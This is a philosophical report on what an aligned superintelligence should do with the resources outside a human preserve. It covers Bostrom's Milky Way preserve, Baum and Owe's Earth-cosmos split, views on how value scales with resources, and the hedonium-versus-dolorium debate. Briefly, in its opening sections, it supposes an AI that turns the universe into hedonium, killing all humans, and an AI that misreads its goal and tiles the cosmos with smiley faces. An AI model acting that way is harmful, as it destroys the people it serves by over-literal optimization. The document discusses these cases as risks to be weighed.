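# How to spend the part of a shared future that is not reserved for humans

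## The question and the main proposals

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. Researchers often suppose that such a system could, given enough time, send machines to other stars and turn the matter there into whatever it aimed to make. An aligned superintelligence would aim at what its makers intended, so they would have to decide how to use those resources. Several writers propose that humans keep some of the reachable resources and that the rest go to other ends. In this report, a long-term arrangement of this kind is a compromise future, and the resources outside the human portion are the non-human share. This share may still contain minds that resemble human ones. It is "non-human" only in that the humans of Earth and their descendants do not hold it for their own use.

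What should an aligned AI, or the people who instruct it, do with the non-human share? Writers on the compromise have mostly argued for dividing the future and said much less about this question, although the non-human share contains nearly everything there is to divide. Because space is expanding, fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can see today are still within reach of anything that leaves Earth, on the standard cosmological model. That leaves about 20 billion galaxies and roughly 10^22 stars (a cautious count gives at least 10^21). If humans kept the whole Milky Way, they would hold one of those 20 billion galaxies.

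### The compromise

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right, and supposes that the moral truth turns out to be a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom's alternative is to give the AI everything except a small preserve, "say, the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years (pp. 219–220, quoted at length in Haggstrom 2014, *Superintelligence odds and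 ends II*).

Bostrom endorses the preserve mildly, supposing that one might prefer it and adding in parentheses "as I would be inclined to do". He uses this preference to make the point that someone who holds it can give morality great weight without giving it absolute priority. He supposes hedonism in the passage and does not argue for it there.

Bostrom defends the preserve by arguing that the AI would still achieve almost all of the good it could have achieved, and humanity would survive. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, rejects this appeal to fractions. The choice between a universe of pure hedonium and the same universe with a Milky Way preserve changes only the Milky Way, so in his view the other galaxies have no bearing on it. He imagines 10^24 beings thriving in the preserve where 10^45 even happier ones could have lived. Bostrom's argument seems to him as misguided as justifying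 a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he disputes that someone who acts on it while believing hedonistic utilitarianism to be true can claim to place great weight on morality.

The objection has force against someone who thinks each galaxy adds value regardless of the others, but much less against someone who wants the preserve because killing every living human would be wrong whatever the total. Haggstrom's way of counting also has a consequence for the non-human share that he does not draw. If absolute amounts matter, using that share one per cent less well than possible wastes the equivalent of 200 million galaxies, while the preserve takes up one.

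Seth Baum and Andrea Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute give the idea its fullest treatment in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022). They imagine a genie that grants humanity one wish. The genie can do anything that physics permits, including rebuilding distant planets, but it cannot do its own moral reasoning. Humans therefore cannot simply wish for it to "do whatever is good" and have to name a goal. Many goals would lead the genie to replace humans, since human bodies did not evolve to hold as much moral value as possible. Baum and Owe ask whether humanity should accept replacement by something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die, and they find strong intuitions on both sides.

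They propose to preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and to "radically optimize" the rest of the accessible cosmos, which means rearranging it to score as high as possible on some criterion. They say Bostrom advocates the Milky Way plan, but his own text supports only a weaker claim.

Baum and Owe offer several reasons for the split. Neither side gives up much, since even a preserve the size of the Milky Way leaves almost everything for optimization, and Earth life has so far sent only five probes on their way out of the Solar System. A plan that most factions can accept also lowers the danger of war over who gets to instruct the AI. The preserve is also a hedge against mistakes. An AI that misread an instruction to maximize happiness might fill the cosmos with smiley faces, which could be worth nothing, but Earth would still be there. They acknowledge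 in a footnote that the hedge works only if the failure stays outside the preserve. They also concede that someone who cares only about optimization should want Earth optimized too, and that they cannot definitively refute this view.

The plan leaves three things open: where the boundary runs, which criterion governs the optimized region, and what happens inside the preserve. Baum and Owe leave them open on purpose, so that people with very different ethics could accept the plan. A utilitarian and an ecocentrist, who values whole ecosystems for their own sake, can both agree to the division because each can imagine a different criterion for the optimized region. Their agreement covers only the division, and Baum and Owe grant that people could go on disagreeing about all three variables. The second variable, what to optimize for, applies to nearly all of the accessible cosmos. In the *Publications*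 list on his website, Baum describes the version he published alone in the journal *Futures* in April 2026 as "a rough proposal".

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, reaches the same kind of division through trade. It supposes that most people want a common-sense utopia, a society like the present one without its worst flaws, and that a minority are utilitarians who want as much welfare as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both groups get a future very close to the best they could hope for.

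*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses a small model to show why this works. Nearby resources count 100 times as much as distant ones under ordinary values, and the reverse is true under exotic values, such as maximizing total wellbeing. If each side takes half of everything, each scores 50.5. If the ordinary side takes everything near and the exotic side everything far, each scores 100. The whole gain comes from the assumed factor of 100, and it would disappear if both sides valued near and distant resources equally. The essay puts the likelihood of such an outcome at only around 5%.

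### Welfare, totals and digital minds

Most proposals for the share start from welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasant experience and the absence of suffering. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

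One case shows how the three theories differ. A novelist dies happy, believing that thousands of readers loved her book, when in fact nobody read it. A hedonist would say her life went as well as if the belief had been true. A desire theorist would say it went worse, because the novelist wanted readers and had none. An objective-list theorist would also say it went worse, because of the missing achievement and the false belief, even if she had cared about neither. People who hold these theories would use 20 billion galaxies quite differently. A hedonist would look for whatever produces the most pleasure, while an objective-list theorist would want minds that know things, make things and form friendships. The term "utilitronium" is neutral between the theories and means matter arranged to produce as much welfare as possible, whatever welfare turns out to be.

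Comparing populations of different sizes requires a principle in addition to an account of welfare. According to the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and another has a trillion people with a welfare of 5 each. The totals are 800 billion and 5 trillion, so the second world is better on the total view, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. Ranking by average welfare would reverse the order. The total view can be combined with any of the three accounts of welfare, and it explains much of the interest in distant galaxies, since more matter can support more lives.

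Those lives would probably not be biological. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose welfare matters morally, and it could exist in places where biological bodies cannot survive. No one knows whether a computer can be conscious, and scientists and philosophers have no agreed test for it. If no computer can be conscious, hedonism implies that a galaxy filled only with computers would contain no welfare.

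Some people also care about things other than welfare. Baum and Owe allow for this by letting their criterion be a mixture, and they give the example of happiness together with biodiversity.

### Proposed uses of the share

The simplest proposal is to fill the share with pleasure. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might do this. It would first make computronium, matter in the best configuration for computing, and then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. *Stratified Utopia* mentions both a vast number of small minds and a single enormous one as possible results. Matter used this way is called hedonium, and a future filled with it is the standard example of a monoculture, a future made almost wholly of copies of one kind of life or experience.

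A second proposal is to create many civilizations of digital minds whose lives include relationships, projects and histories. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that with very advanced technology the accessible universe could sustain a very large population of people living happy lives, so each year of delay in settling it is an enormous loss. The inhabitants need not be much like present humans. *Stratified Utopia* describes outer layers that include simulated worlds whose residents still value love and science but live under whatever physics suits them best. Layers further out contain agents that pursue discovery or freedom and are not human in any meaningful sense.

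Supporters of the third proposal, open-ended growth, want life, knowledge or complexity to keep spreading and developing, with no final state and no direction fixed beforehand. One branch concerns living things. Owe's *Greening the Universe* makes an environmental case for expanding into space, with nonhuman entities and values among the things to protect and promote. A cheaper version would send microbes to lifeless planets. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, small nations and wealthy individuals will very soon be able to afford this, although the ethicist Asher Soryl and a co-author advise waiting for now. Baum and Owe describe a related plan in which an AI optimizes regions of space as it expands. If it discovers a better criterion along the way, it would leave the regions it had already optimized as they were and apply the new criterion only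 beyond them, and it could repeat this indefinitely.

Another option is to do nothing with the share. Environmental philosophers have argued that natural processes, meaning those no technological civilization has altered, are valuable in themselves. The processes that shaped lifeless planets also gave rise to life on Earth, so anyone who wants to protect Earth's evolutionary history has some reason to protect natural processes elsewhere. Others add that it is parochial to impose Earth's ideas of value on other worlds. Since the cosmos changes by itself and nobody could freeze it, these philosophers ask only that Earth's civilization not remake it quickly and radically.

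Baum and Owe accept the logic of this argument but doubt its premise. Hardly anyone would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, which suggests that a living world is worth more than a dead one. Turning dead planets into Earths, or into something better still, then looks like an improvement. They make this claim for at least a large portion of the cosmos and suggest a variant with further preserves around any inhabited worlds. The comparison shows that most people rank life above bare rock, but it is no objection to valuing a planet for its unaltered history, because no improvement can supply that. The dispute is then about how much that history is worth in a place where it matters to no one.

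### The decisions that follow

It may be too early to choose among these uses. MacAskill thinks that people today have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like and that committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of society in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can thrive and people make major decisions through careful reflection. Bostrom gives even impatient utilitarians a reason to wait. He concludes that, although delay loses value, they should care more about the probability that settlement eventually happens than about its speed. The decisions would still have to be made later, and as Baum and Owe point out, analysis done now gives later deliberators a head start.

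How much hangs on them is itself in dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best one that humanity could feasibly reach, and they compare the search for it to sailing for an island. If the island is large, many different uses of the share would land on it and the choice hardly matters. If it is small, a pleasant future could still miss most of what was possible. The size of the island depends partly on how value grows with resources, so that decision comes first and the others follow from it:

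1. How much better is it to have twice the resources, each time using them in the best way?
2. Should the share go to pleasure alone, to civilizations of digital minds or to open-ended growth? Part of the answer is whether the billionth copy of a good experience adds as much as the first.
3. What will the new minds want? Their designers would choose their desires before there was anyone to consult.
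4. Who controls the resources once the new minds exist, the designers or the minds themselves?
5. Which safeguards does the share need? The main dangers are suffering in populated regions, neglect of biological animals, and an AI that maximizes the wrong measure of welfare with great efficiency.
6. How should people with rival moral aims divide the share, if they cannot agree on one use for all of it? One suggestion is to cut space into segments and give each its own criterion.

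## How value grows with resources

Suppose people know the best use of one star system and have to decide what to do with a second. If each further system put to that use adds as much value as the first, they should repeat it across the whole non-human share. If each adds less than the one before, most of the share makes little difference to them, and they could spend it on several ends without losing much value.

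### Linear, bounded and separable views

Saying that one future is twice as good as another requires a scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill build theirs from gambles. They set extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction, and they call any future above 0.5 mostly great. The method works only for moral views that rank all such gambles consistently, and they grant that some reasonable views do not.

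On a linear view, twice the resources, used in the best way, give twice the value. The total view is the standard example, since two galaxies of happy minds contain twice as much welfare as one. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as resources grow. A simple bounded function is v(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is the number of star systems put to good use. One system gives 0.5, nine give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99, but the value never reaches 1.

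Value could also grow without a ceiling but ever more slowly, for example as the square root of resources. On that view, reaching the mostly-great threshold would take a quarter of the resources, perfectly used, compared with half on a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill spend little time on this family because they think it combines most of the defects of bounded and linear views. They also set aside views on which value grows faster than resources. On such views, it would be worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner.

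A view is separable if people who are unaffected by a choice can be ignored when comparing its outcomes. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define this as the condition that X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y, where X and Y are alternative populations and Z is a population that exists either way. The total view is separable, but the view that ranks populations by average welfare is not. Adding a colony whose members each have a welfare of 5 raises the average if everyone else has 4 and lowers it if everyone else has 6, so on the average view, whether the colony is an improvement depends on people it doesn't affect.

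According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, a view is separable in resources at large enough scales if and only if it is linear. If a galaxy adds the same value whatever exists elsewhere, two identical galaxies must add twice as much as one. The claim is limited to large scales because small regions trade and specialize, so one region's output can depend on its neighbours.

A view can be linear in resources even if it gives diminishing weight to welfare within a life. Prioritarians hold that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Tarsney and Thomas classify prioritarianism as additive, because it adjusts each person's welfare and then sums the results. A thousand equally happy people therefore count a thousand times as much as one. Someone who rejects the total view in favour of prioritarianism can still face the same question about distant galaxies.

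### Why a linear view favours a single use

On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using nearly all the accessible resources is necessary to achieve most of that value, but it is far from enough. Each parcel of resources adds value independently of the others, so the best arrangement for one parcel is also best for any other of the same size, and the best plan repeats it until the resources run out. Two arrangements could tie for best only if they produced exactly the same value per unit of resources, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider unlikely. They do not say how large the repeated unit would be. It might be a whole planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

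This argument shows that the best plan has a single use, but not that other plans are much worse. If a second use were 99% as efficient, giving it half the share would lose only 0.5% of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore add the claim that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed across the likely uses, meaning that a few uses produce vastly more value per unit than the ordinary ones.

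Moorhouse and MacAskill rely partly on familiar cases. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all follow fat-tailed distributions, and experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating, but they also cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

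Their more theoretical reasons start from the astronomically large number of ways to arrange matter, most of which achieve nothing. If the value of an arrangement is the product of several independent factors, a low score on any one of them makes the whole product low. They illustrate this with a model in which the value of a whole future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand scores at least 0.48. Uncertainty is another reason to expect a fat tail, because someone who merely suspects that efficiency is fat-tailed has to give the extreme possibilities some weight, which makes her expected distribution fat-tailed as well.

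This evidence supports a wide gap between the best use and a typical use. We can infer much less from it about the gap between the best use and the second best, which matters more because people with a superintelligent adviser would be choosing among a few carefully designed candidates. The survey answers compare the intensity of human experiences, not the resources a machine would need to produce them. On a linear view, the best plan puts all the resources into one use, but how much value a mixed plan would lose depends on efficiencies that nobody has measured.

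Linear views also have consequences that many people find fanatical. They can value a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed utopia that never leaves the Solar System. The near-best future could cover 10^22 star systems, so even if each one were no better than the utopia, the gamble would be worth roughly 10^17 times as much as the guarantee. Someone could accept this valuation and still hold that taking the gamble would be wrong, but the valuation itself strikes many people as mistaken, which gives them a reason to look for a ceiling on value.

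### Ceilings on the universe and on the difference made

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if there is a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole, the most obvious place for one, value in practice grows linearly with the resources humanity uses. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of everything that exists, so there are very probably a vast number of alien civilizations beyond it. Humanity would therefore add only a small amount to an enormous total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

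The function v(x) = x/(x + 1) shows how nearly linear value can be. Suppose that 10^30 good star systems exist elsewhere. Adding n more raises the value by almost exactly n/10^60, a tiny amount. But adding 2 × 10^22 systems raises it almost exactly twice as much as adding 10^22, falling short by about one part in a hundred million. Only these ratios matter for choices about the share, so someone with this view would choose as though her view were linear.

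Tarsney and Thomas prove results of this kind for a range of views that are not additive. The average view is the easiest to check. Suppose N people live elsewhere with an average welfare of a, and a project adds n people, each with a welfare of w. The average rises by n(w − a)/(N + n). When N is far larger than n, this is nearly n(w − a)/N, which doubles whenever n doubles. The average view then gives the same rankings as a critical-level view, which counts each new life as its welfare minus a fixed threshold, here equal to a.

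The background size needed depends on the options being compared. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real backgrounds, which include past animals on Earth, are at least much larger than the present and near-future human population. That would not be enough for choices about 10^22 star systems, where the straight-line result requires a background much larger than the whole share. Only aliens could make the background that large, and nobody has observed any. If only one good system existed elsewhere, filling the share would raise v from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first few systems would account for most of the gain.

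A ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. It would have to be low enough for humanity to get near it. With the function x/(x + 10^30), for example, value would still grow almost linearly up to 10^22 systems. A lower ceiling would avoid this, but the view would then conflict with a basic principle about risk.

The principle is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) uses a fair coin to show the conflict. The table gives the goodness of the whole world under each option, where s is a positive bonus.

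| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + s |

A and B each give an even chance of a worse and a better outcome. The worse outcome is 10 under both, and the better one is 20 under A and 20 + s under B, so B dominates. But A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + s on tails. Someone who uses v to score the difference she makes would value A at 10/11, or about 0.91, and B at less than 0.5, so she would choose A even if s were a billion.

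Greaves and colleagues discuss donors who dislike the risk of achieving nothing. They conclude that someone with such preferences is not motivated purely by a concern for how good the world is, though they stop short of calling the preferences immoral. They also show that these preferences can lead a group to a worse outcome. Suppose two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives and does a slight harm, and a risky project, which saves either none or four. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds. Each person chooses the safe project, and together they save four lives and do the harm twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives with no harm. Several parties who each controlled part of the share could end up with a worse result in the same way.

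Violating stochastic dominance is a serious drawback, since even people who reject maximizing expected value usually accept dominance. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes dominance as a general theory of rational choice. He argues that when people are uncertain enough about the background value of their options, dominance supports most of the plausible conclusions of expected-value reasoning but avoids most of its obligations to pursue tiny chances of huge rewards.

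The forum post *Better difference-making views* suggests one way to repair these views, which is to sort each option's outcomes before measuring differences, so that it doesn't matter which outcome goes with heads. In the coin case, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + s. The differences are then 10 and 10 for A, and 10 and 10 + s for B, so B ranks higher, as it should. Most of the repaired views have other problems. The ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available, and the views may favour long-shot bets even more strongly than expected value does. If they do, people who adopted a ceiling to avoid fanaticism would have gained little.

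### Adding up goods and bads

Anyone who puts a low upper limit on the value of the difference humanity makes also has to decide how to count suffering. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the bounded function to the result. Separate aggregation applies the function to the goods and to the bads, then subtracts. The order hardly matters on a linear view, but it can greatly change the result on a bounded one.

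Suppose the same v extends to negative amounts as v(−x) = −x/(x + 1), and one bad star system exactly cancels one good one. With 10^22 good systems and one bad one, separate aggregation gives v(10^22) − v(1), which is almost exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Joint aggregation gives v(10^22 − 1), which is almost exactly 1.

| Good systems | Bad systems | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
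| 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10^22 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 | 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 | 10^21 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Under separate aggregation, the single bad system removes half of the total value, although it is only one part in 10^22. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. Someone who accepted this method would gain almost nothing by settling more than a few dozen systems and would care intensely about keeping each of them free of suffering. If the badness of suffering has no lower limit, as many people believe, avoiding it matters even more. Counting each bad system as a full −1 would bring the fourth row to 0, and any further bad system would make the future worse than extinction.

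A floor on badness leads to results that are hard to accept. Suppose a future contains a million bad systems and no good ones. Under separate aggregation, its value is just above the floor of −1, and adding 10^20 more bad systems and one good one would raise it to about −0.5. Under joint aggregation, the floor makes some terrible gambles count as improvements. A future with a net total of −10 has a value of −0.91, while an even chance of a net total of zero or limitless misery has an expected value of about −0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore regard separate aggregation without a floor as perhaps the least implausible bounded view.

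Joint aggregation avoids the excessive focus on single bad systems, but one objection is that it produces "scale tipping". If a future contains 10^17 bad systems and exactly 10^17 good ones, the net total is zero, so the future is worth the same as extinction. Adding one good system raises the value to 0.5, and adding nine raises it to 0.9. It seems absurd that a pleasant society around one star could turn a future with that much misery from worthless into mostly great.

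The force of the objection depends on how often the balance would be that close. A linear view has a zero point in the same place, but crossing it changes the value by only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The slope is so steep under joint aggregation because the ceiling is low. In a future with ten good systems for every bad one, joint aggregation gives nearly 1 and no tipping occurs, but the misery of 10^21 systems then counts for nothing, which may trouble people more than the tipping does. Removing the floor, so that net bads count without limit, does not solve this. It also means that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future with 10^22 more bad systems than good ones has an expected value of −10^10, while no good future can be worth more than 1. Someone with this view might prefer extinction to almost any settlement of space.

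Joint aggregation still leaves the best plan unchanged, because v always rises with the net total and so is highest when the total is highest. The ceiling only makes the loss from departing from that plan small. If one use were a thousand times as efficient as another, filling all 10^22 systems with the worse use would be worth as much as putting 10^19 systems to the better one, and the loss would be only about 10^-19 of the possible value. A person with a bounded view could therefore give most of the share to other people's aims and lose very little of what they value. A mixture is better than a single use only if value diminishes separately for each kind of thing in it.

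### Value that diminishes group by group

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) applies this kind of diminishing value to groups of beings. The paper starts from the possibility that digital minds could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. If the resources for one happy human could support ten such minds, each with a hundred times the human's welfare, then replacing the human with them would make the world better on the total, average and prioritarian views. So repeating the step until no humans remain would make it better still. Hong assumes that digital minds can have welfare and asks what theory that counts only welfare could block this conclusion.

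The proposal is to add up the welfare of each group, apply a function g to each group's total, and then sum the results. The function g is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, so a group's further gains count for less as the group becomes better off. For humans and digital minds the formula is

O = g(w_d) + g(w_h),

where w_d is the total welfare of the digital minds and w_h that of the humans.

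The ideal division depends heavily on the shape of g. If g is the square root and the digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources and the digital minds the rest. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share falls to about 0.01%. If g is the natural logarithm, each group gets half regardless of efficiency, because the efficiency advantage only adds a constant, which is the same for every division. Hong chose the square root for its simplicity, so the 0.1% is no evidence about how much humans should have.

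The same formula applies inside the non-human share if it is divided among several kinds of mind. If value grows with the square root of resources, each kind would receive an amount in proportion to its efficiency, so inefficient kinds would get some, but very little. If value grows with the logarithm, all kinds would receive equal amounts.

Much then depends on what counts as a group. If all minds form one group, the view gives the same rankings as the total view. If each individual is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those whose defining features help to explain large differences in welfare, and leaves a full theory for later. Dividing a population into groups could also raise its score without raising total welfare. With the square root, one group with a welfare of 1,000 scores 31.6, but two groups with 500 each score 44.7. Mildly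 oppressing a society's bald members could therefore count as an improvement, because it could make them a separate group.

To prevent this, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable, so creating a new group makes the world neither better nor worse. The theory therefore gives no reason either to fill the non-human share with new kinds of mind or to leave it empty. It applies only once the groups exist. It then implies that a world with both humans and digital minds can be better than one in which digital minds have replaced the humans.

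Hong also raises the case of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living and a tiny, very happy elite. If g is concave enough, creating one more moderately happy member of the elite can be better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the vast population. If g(x) = x/(x + 1) and total welfare is 10^12 in the vast population and 100 in the elite, the doubling adds half a trillionth, while an extra elite life with a welfare of 10 adds almost a thousandth. Hong is prepared either to accept such results or to change how welfare adds up within a group. The example shows that protecting small groups can conflict with helping the worst off. The Saturation View, a later proposal, applies diminishing value to near-duplicate experiences instead of groups.

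### Infinite value

Every sum so far has assumed a finite universe. If space is infinite, it may contain infinitely many happy beings and infinitely many miserable ones, and subtracting one infinity from the other has no defined answer. Even if all the beings were happy, adding 20 billion galaxies of flourishing or of torment would not change the infinite total. The simple total therefore cannot rank uses of the share, and Tarsney and Thomas restrict most of their results to finite populations. A natural solution is to compare two outcomes only where they differ. Separable views allow this, and the difference would usually be finite because the number of reachable galaxies is finite. This solution fails if a civilization could itself produce infinite value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone with a total view might then try to maximize the probability of doing so. She would pursue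 the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to that probability. But if some infinite amounts of value are greater than others, she would still want as much value as she could get, and her choices would look linear again.

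## Filling space with the most efficient pleasure

On a linear view, the best plan repeats a single use across the whole share. The best-known candidate for that use is hedonium, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. Hedonism is the right account of welfare.
2. The total view is the right way to compare outcomes.
3. Some arrangement of matter produces far more pleasure per joule of energy than any ordinary society could.
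4. The reachable supply of matter and energy is fixed, so a joule spent on one use is lost to every other.

It follows that the best outcome puts practically every joule into the most efficient arrangement, whatever that turns out to be.

Hedonists value only pleasure minus suffering. If they also accept the total view, they add it up without regard to who has it or what else the world contains, so the best use of resources is whichever produces the most. How much they would lose by choosing another use depends on the gap in efficiency. If happy civilizations produced a thousandth as much pleasure per joule as hedonium, choosing them would mean losing 99.9% of the possible pleasure. Hedonists have to choose between the two because resources are fixed. With unlimited energy, there would be room for both.

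Most critics reject hedonism. Some reject the total view, which matters more to the argument than it first appears because it implies that the billionth copy of a blissful moment is worth as much as the first. Hardly anyone disputes that resources are limited.

The evidence for the efficiency gap is indirect. Carl Shulman, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), an essay on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, points out that life on Earth uses only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy output, and that animal nervous systems use only part of that fraction. Very efficient computers could also run copies of those nervous systems with much less energy. These facts make it very likely that a designer could produce more pleasure than biology does. They are weaker evidence that hedonium would produce much more pleasure than a well-designed digital civilization, since the civilization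 would run on the same efficient hardware.

The argument also assumes that all pleasures can be compared on one scale. Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, finds that our intuitions about this conflict. He defends dimensionalism, the theory that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Without such a scale, there might be no one arrangement that produces the most pleasure per joule.

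### What hedonium might be

According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Hedonium*, Shulman introduced the term in his 2012 essay. The definition specifies what the material must achieve but almost nothing about what it would look like. Moorhouse and MacAskill's two examples suggest that the repeated unit could be as large as a planet or as small as a sugar cube.

On some views, it matters a great deal how welfare is divided among lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if each extra year adds less to a life's welfare than the year before, the total view favours many short lives over a few long ones. On a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed threshold for each new life, the same short lives could make the world worse. If the threshold is 10, a trillion momentary minds with a welfare of 1 each would have a total value of minus nine trillion, even though each felt only bliss.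 The threshold would subtract only 10 from a single enormous mind with a welfare of a trillion. Two people who both want to fill a galaxy with pleasure could therefore disagree about whether a plan was the best possible or a disaster.

They could disagree even if they both accepted classical utilitarianism, which combines hedonism and the total view with a duty to bring about the best outcome. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, they would still need to agree on what pleasure is and on which sizes and types of brain, or other physical structure, produce it most efficiently. Even if both believed that the right computation is enough for a mind, they would also have to agree on which experiences are best. Computers might support a vast range of experiences, including kinds no human has had or could have without becoming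 a different person.

The essay's argument assumes that there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. If so, no objective fact settles how valuable an experience is, and the preferences that humans share are far too coarse to single out one experience among so many. A hedonist could resist by treating the intensity of pleasure as a psychological fact that researchers might one day measure. The two utilitarians would then have something to be right or wrong about, but they would not know which design to build until someone had measured it.

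There are also doubts about whether hedonium would feel anything. In an interview with Ludwig Raal on his own website, HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce denies that any classical digital computer can solve the binding problem, the question of how separate processes in a brain combine into one unified experience. If he is right, hedonium would need some other kind of hardware.

Another doubt is whether copying a happy experience creates more happiness. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that a process has genuine understanding only if its symbols correspond to real objects. On this view, running a recording of someone's joy at a friend's return a trillion times, with no friend and no return, might not add any genuine happiness. The objection works best against copied scenes from human life. Pearce observes that orgasmic bliss has no "intentional object", meaning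 it is not about anything, and a hedonist could say that such pleasure has no symbols that could fail to refer. Armstrong's argument would then rule out only some ways of making hedonium.

### Whether pleasure is as cheap as pain

Someone who plans to produce pleasure on this scale also has to think about pain. Shulman calls computronium optimized for pain "dolorium". He writes H for the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D for the pain that dolorium yields. If a civilization spends q_h joules on hedonium and q_d on dolorium, the balance is approximately

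q_h × H − q_d × D.

He leaves everything else out of the sum because it would be too small to matter. All human and animal life would be negligible, and even computers working on other tasks would seem to count for orders of magnitude less.

Shulman expects by default that H equals D. If feeling pleasure requires access to conscious reflection and connections to memory and decision-making, so does feeling pain, and the two should need similar amounts of hardware. The worst human pains do seem stronger than the best pleasures, but Shulman attributes this to evolution. An animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from one act of sex, so natural selection made deadly injury more painful than orgasm is pleasurable. A designer of hedonium would have no such reason to limit pleasure.

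In the comments below the essay, Gwern objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there may be more ways to be in agony than in bliss. He adds that stimulating peripheral nerves easily causes horrific pain, while pleasure seems hard to induce. If painful states are disordered and pleasant ones ordered, pleasure would need more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replies that pain goes with disorder in animals because it evolved to signal damage, and an artificial mind need not work that way. His reply removes a reason to expect an asymmetry, but it gives no evidence that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. That remains a starting assumption for people who know very little about how either feeling arises.

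Others reject the starting assumption. Knutsson (2017) grants that designers could produce beings with more pleasure and more pain than humans can feel, and his reply to Shulman focuses on the energy efficiency and intensity of the two. The Center for Reducing Suffering points to theories on which people mainly seek to satisfy bothersome needs, so nothing is better than perfect contentment. Some Epicureans also hold that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If these views are right, H has a low upper limit that better engineering can't raise, while D may have no such limit.

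Suppose a civilization spends 5% of its energy on hedonium and 1% on dolorium, which it might produce through malice or war. If H and D are equal, the net result is as good as spending 4% on hedonium alone. If D is ten times H, the net result is as bad as spending 5% on something as painful as hedonium is pleasant. Shulman concludes that the outlook for hedonists is good, since even weak benevolence could make hedonium more common than dolorium, but that conclusion depends on H and D being close.

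### Shockwaves and gradients of bliss

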